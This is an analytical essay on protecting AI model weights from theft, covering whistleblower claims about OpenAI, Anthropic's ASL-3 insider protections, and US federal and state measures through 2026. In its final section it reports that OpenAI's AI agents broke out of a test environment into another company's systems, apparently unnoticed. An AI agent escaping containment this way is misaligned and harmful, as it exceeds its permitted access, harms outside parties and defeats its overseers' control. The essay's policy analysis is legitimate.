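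The breach is weak evidence for or against Saunders's warning, because the hacker was an outsider who stole information about the technology, while Saunders was describing insiders who could have taken the models themselves.

Leopold Aschenbrenner managed technical work at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI. After the breach, he sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said the company fired him for leaking other information, and he called the decision political. A spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI appreciated his concerns, that they had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, said the company had started investing in security years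 before ChatGPT.

Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Leike all worked on AI safety at OpenAI and left with complaints about its security. Their agreement is some evidence, but they are not independent witnesses. Leike had been Saunders's manager, and all three had fallen out with the company over more than security. None of them published technical details that an outsider could check. OpenAI probably had serious weaknesses in its internal controls for part of the period from 2021 to 2024, but Saunders is the only source for the figure of "hundreds".

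In June 2024 the Times asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, whether her company's newest model could be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. "No, probably not," she said, though she thought it might later speed something up for a bad actor. If that was also true of GPT-4, its theft would have cost OpenAI a great deal of money without putting the public in much danger. Saunders was more worried about an equally careless company with a much more capable model.

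### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand now

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to its newest model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a grade in Anthropic's own safety policy and has no fixed relation to RAND's SL3.

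Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls. Employees who wanted access to the weights had to log in with a physical key and go through the kind of two-party control it had proposed for the whole industry in 2023. Anthropic had also begun to cap the speed of traffic leaving the systems that hold the weights, but it called these caps preliminary and expected to tighten them. About 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of its target range of 5 to 10 percent.

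Under the standard, Anthropic promises strong protection against most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and broad, untargeted campaigns by states. The standard excludes state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic, around ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders. A footnote defines these insiders by access rather than skill, as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. Insiders who can do neither are classed as "basic".

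The standard would cover only some of the hundreds of engineers in Saunders's claim. It covers an engineer whose job doesn't involve the weights and who gets in through a flaw. It doesn't cover researchers whose jobs allow them to request access, a group that may well have included Saunders. Two-party control still makes theft harder for these researchers, but Anthropic doesn't claim to be highly protected against them.

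Critics objected that Anthropic had narrowed the standard only days before it took effect, and suspected that the company could not otherwise have met it. They also asked about the cloud companies whose data centres run Anthropic's models. If their staff count as insiders, the promise to resist corporate spies doesn't cover some of the people best placed to spy. Anthropic does require these companies to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders.

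Anthropic excluded the strongest outside attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. This reasoning is plausible for a state that already employs weapons scientists. It is less plausible for an employee acting alone, who could sell the weights or post them online for people without that expertise.

Anthropic has since changed the policy behind the standard. It had originally promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, as Williams and Freund explained in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but in 2026 it revised some of these commitments. Its security plans are now in a separate published roadmap. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version contained almost no meaningful commitments about when to release a model.

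OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with laws in California and the European Union, lists encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logs among its protections for unreleased weights. To guard against insiders, OpenAI screens and trains its staff and contractors, watches for unusual activity and restricts outgoing traffic by default. Unlike Anthropic's standard, the framework's security section doesn't specify which attackers these measures are meant to stop, so it is harder to tell whether OpenAI has fallen short.

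In August 2026, almost two years after the hearing, OpenAI reported that it had reconfigured its research systems to remove potentially vulnerable shared services and reduce "standing privileges", meaning access that people or programs hold permanently.

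## What Congress, the executive and the states did about weight security

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their security though no general federal law required them to protect model weights. The federal government acted on weights several times after 2023, but its binding measures did not last. California has a law in force that mostly requires disclosure.

| Measure | What it asks for on weights | Binding on developers? | Position in December 2026 |
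|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Limited access, insider-threat programme | No | Open-ended promise |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Nothing on theft; limits on transferring models abroad | No | Not enacted |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Reports on who holds weights and how they protect them | Yes | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Licences to export certain closed weights | Yes, but never enforced | Repealed |
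| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, June 2025 | Government playbook against theft | No | Introduced in both chambers |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Published account of how weights are secured | Yes | In force |
| Executive Order 14409 and a security memorandum, June 2026 | Voluntary cooperation; weights not named | No | In effect |
| Directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | No access to two models for foreign nationals | Yes | Lifted after 18 days |

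Testimony can only have influenced a measure that came after it. Influence is more likely if the measure's wording matches what the witness asked for, and more likely still if its drafters cite the witness. People who draft orders and bills rarely record where they got an idea, so a missing citation is only weak evidence against influence.

### Promises and reports, 2023

On 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei testified, seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, accepted eight voluntary commitments. In the third, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it, to run a strong programme for detecting insider threats, and to store and use the weights in a suitably secure environment. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration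 Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, an Associated Press report carried by PBS (2023), noted that the commitments did not specify who would enforce them.

The promise applied only to models more powerful than any already released, and the White House listed GPT-4 among the released ones. So even if the weaknesses Saunders described lasted beyond July 2023, OpenAI could have left GPT-4 accessible to hundreds of engineers without breaking the promise, though the promise would have covered GPT-4's successor.

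Amodei's company had already made the commitments when he testified, so his testimony can't have prompted them. The companies and the White House had probably discussed these ideas in private before he repeated some of them in public. The White House also called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations, so it was already planning further measures before he spoke.

Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the hearing, were the people most likely to act on Amodei's testimony. About six weeks later they published an outline for a law, which AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces. An independent body would license developers of advanced models, on condition that they managed risks, tested models before release and reported incidents. Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries.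 The outline does not mention weights, theft or cybersecurity.

The senators' outline matches Amodei's spoken testimony. It includes testing and auditing, which he had chosen as his priority, and Hawley's concern about China. It omits the mandatory security standards, which appeared only in Amodei's written statement. The overlap is only modest evidence that he influenced the outline, because Altman had already proposed licensing to the same subcommittee in May 2023.

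The first binding federal measure on weights was Executive Order 14110, which the White House (2023) issued on 30 October. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report who owned and held the weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the reporting requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

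A company with poor security could comply with the order by describing that security accurately. The order would still have given officials a way to find out which developers were careless, a question no senator had asked Amodei. But he had wanted standards that companies had to meet, and the order's wording is closer to the July commitments than to his statement. The order looks like part of a policy that was already under way and that his testimony supported. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

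### The export rule that nobody enforced

In its last week, the Biden administration introduced an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Sending these weights abroad would require authorisation, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* that the rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if the closed model's training had exceeded 10^26 operations. The exemption for closed models would therefore have widened each time someone released a more powerful open model.

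The rule also set strict security conditions for storing the most advanced weights abroad. These came closer than any other federal measure to the standards Amodei had requested, but they would not have protected weights kept in the United States. The rule came 18 months after his testimony and addressed his concern about models leaving the country. BIS justified it on national security and foreign policy grounds, and most of it was about chips, which the government had begun restricting well before he testified. He may have influenced the rule, but his influence is hard to separate from that of competition with China.

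Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. Senator Cruz had attacked the rule at a hearing the previous week. On 25 June, six weeks after the government abandoned the rule, Clark asked the House China committee for similar export restrictions on certain weights.

The announcement did not repeal the export rule, which remained legally in effect. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, whether Commerce had followed the proper procedure. In May 2026, the GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (GAO, 2026) that the refusal to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce was required to submit to Congress. Pillsbury, a law firm, advised companies dealing in covered weights to keep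 checking their transactions against the export rule, since the government has five years to bring a case.

On 2 December 2026, Gayed (2026) reported in the investor newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that Commerce had formally repealed the rule. The repeal was apparently part of a new chip rule that took effect on 19 November, which requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. I infer this because Gayed mentions the same exemption for American-owned companies in five countries as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

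This is close to what Chhabra had asked the Senate for in December 2025. His testimony matches the November rule in date and wording more closely than any of the testimony on weights matches a federal measure. But Morrison Foerster also described worldwide attention to the diversion of chips to China and an expectation of close scrutiny by Congress, so Commerce had other reasons to act.

### The playbook bill and the state laws

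On 11 June 2025, four House members introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill specifically about the theft of AI. It would direct the National Security Agency (NSA) to write a playbook for defending the most dangerous AI systems against states and other well-funded thieves. The NSA would look for weak points at developers and data centres, and work out which levels of security, if any, would need substantial government involvement. It would also describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government environment, including weight protection, access controls and staff vetting. Under a separate clause, this analysis would not authorise any regulation or enforcement.

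The bill, which covers weight theft and insider threats, followed testimony by Amodei and Saunders. Clark appeared two weeks after the bill, so his testimony can't have influenced it, although two of its sponsors, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, led the committee that heard him. RAND is a more convincing source for the bill than any witness. The bill directs the NSA to work with a federally funded research centre that has studied how to secure AI models against nation-states, which closely fits RAND. The question about government involvement also follows RAND's judgement that SL5 would require help from the national security agencies.

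The sponsors talked about China. Congressman Gottheimer's office cited evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation to take insights from American models (*Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). The bill's definition of theft is broad enough to cover this because it includes exploiting public interfaces. None of the four sponsors mentioned a witness in the announcement. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill, as MacKenzie reported in *New Bill Would Create "AI Security Playbook"*. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate version, according to FedScoop. Senator Kelly's office listed sabotage as a concern alongside theft in *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*.

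California went further with SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they prevent outsiders and their own staff from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A developer might therefore never have to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen its weights and used them quietly.

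SB 53's references to unreleased weights and to insiders are closer to the 2023 White House commitments than to any witness's testimony to Congress. The law also protects whistleblowers, as Saunders had requested. A few weeks before he testified, California's legislature had already passed similar protections in SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. New York will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. If the auditors look at security, they could check who can actually access the weights, which is hard to learn from a company's published framework.

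### Voluntary help, June 2026

The Trump administration has mostly offered companies cooperation. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked defence, homeland security and intelligence officials to help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. On 2 June 2026 the White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The access comes with terms on cybersecurity and insider risk, presumably to stop officials or contractors from leaking what they are shown. The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

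The Congressional Research Service noted that developers can decline to take part. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about many companies' models could attract attackers.

Three days later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. The agencies may share intelligence about attackers, run practice attacks, help vet staff, strengthen data centres and work with companies on research they can't do alone. They may also give technical support similar to what defence contractors receive. The memorandum is the most practical federal response to RAND's top security levels, although it mentions distillation and not weights.

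In April 2026, Toner asked the Senate Judiciary Committee to consider removing legal obstacles to vetting staff. The memorandum's offer to help with vetting followed within weeks. The Readiness Act had included vetting a year earlier, so she did not introduce the idea, though she may have strengthened the case for it.

On 4 June, between the order and the memorandum, a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity, transcribed in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. The chairman, Andy Ogles, opened by discussing AI that finds software flaws, China's open-weight models and abilities "distilled from our own laboratories". He warned about a foreign adversary copying an American model, stripping out its safeguards and releasing it. Amodei had given a similar warning in 2023, but the copying now seemed to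 happen through distillation. Chris Meserole, who runs the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum, said any serious effort to secure critical infrastructure had to address distillation.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 still called for a law on weights (Anthropic, 2026). The law would require large developers to maintain a security programme able to resist outsiders and insiders. Developers would describe the programme publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request. They would regularly test their defences by trying to break in, then tell the agency what kinds of weakness they had found and whether they had fixed them. They would also have to report any unauthorised exfiltration of weights within 15 days, even if no one had been hurt, which would close the gap in SB 53.

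The proposal is less specific about protection than Anthropic's 2023 post, which called for two-party control and named two software standards. Anthropic now asked for security "scaled to the consequences of compromise", which leaves much room for disagreement about how much is enough, but it offered the government better ways to check compliance. The proposal would exempt developers with less than $500 million in annual AI revenue unless they spent more than $1 billion a year on research and development, which would spare small competitors the cost.

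The Congressional Research Service described a proposed federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that would address the security testing of frontier models. In July it was still a discussion draft.

### Access as an export

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees in the United States, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Commerce let a group of trusted partners back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Five senators described these events in a letter of 3 August, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026).

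US export law already treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. The directive extended this reasoning to the use of a model, even though the weights did not move. In 2023, Amodei had compared theft to export to argue that companies should guard their weights. Three years later, the government used the idea against his company by treating ordinary access as an export.

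The directive also addressed a different danger. According to the senators, the government's concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things it is meant to refuse. Better protection of the weights would not have fixed that. Meanwhile, Commerce still had a formal export control on weights but was declining to enforce it.

Barring foreign staff reduces the number of people who might steal a model, but it excludes people by nationality. RAND and Anthropic had both recommended restricting access according to what people's jobs require. A bar on foreign staff would not have affected an American engineer able to exploit the kind of flaw Saunders described.

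The five senators, who included Kelly, a sponsor of the Senate's playbook bill, accepted that the security concern might have been real but objected to a secret and unpredictable process. They feared it would push customers towards Chinese models. They asked the administration nine questions, none of them about stolen weights, which covered its standards, its legal authority and how a company could appeal.

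### The letters after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

In a letter on 31 July, Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat on his subcommittee, asked OpenAI for a briefing. They expressed concern that OpenAI's controls had failed and that the company had seemingly not noticed at the time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). In a letter on 9 September, Blumenthal asked OpenAI for a list of similar incidents and asked whether it had limited an outside investigation. He argued that the episode showed the need for mandatory independent audits under his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026).

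Neither letter mentioned weight theft, but the incident is relevant to it because many of the controls that contain a misbehaving AI agent also hinder a thief. If OpenAI didn't notice its own agents attacking another company, it might also miss a careful employee copying weight files.

Blumenthal could have made this connection, because he had chaired the September 2024 hearing where Saunders described weak internal controls at the same company. He relied instead on recent press reports and outside researchers. His call for audits matches Toner's testimony at that hearing, but he and Hawley had already included audits in their outline a year earlier.
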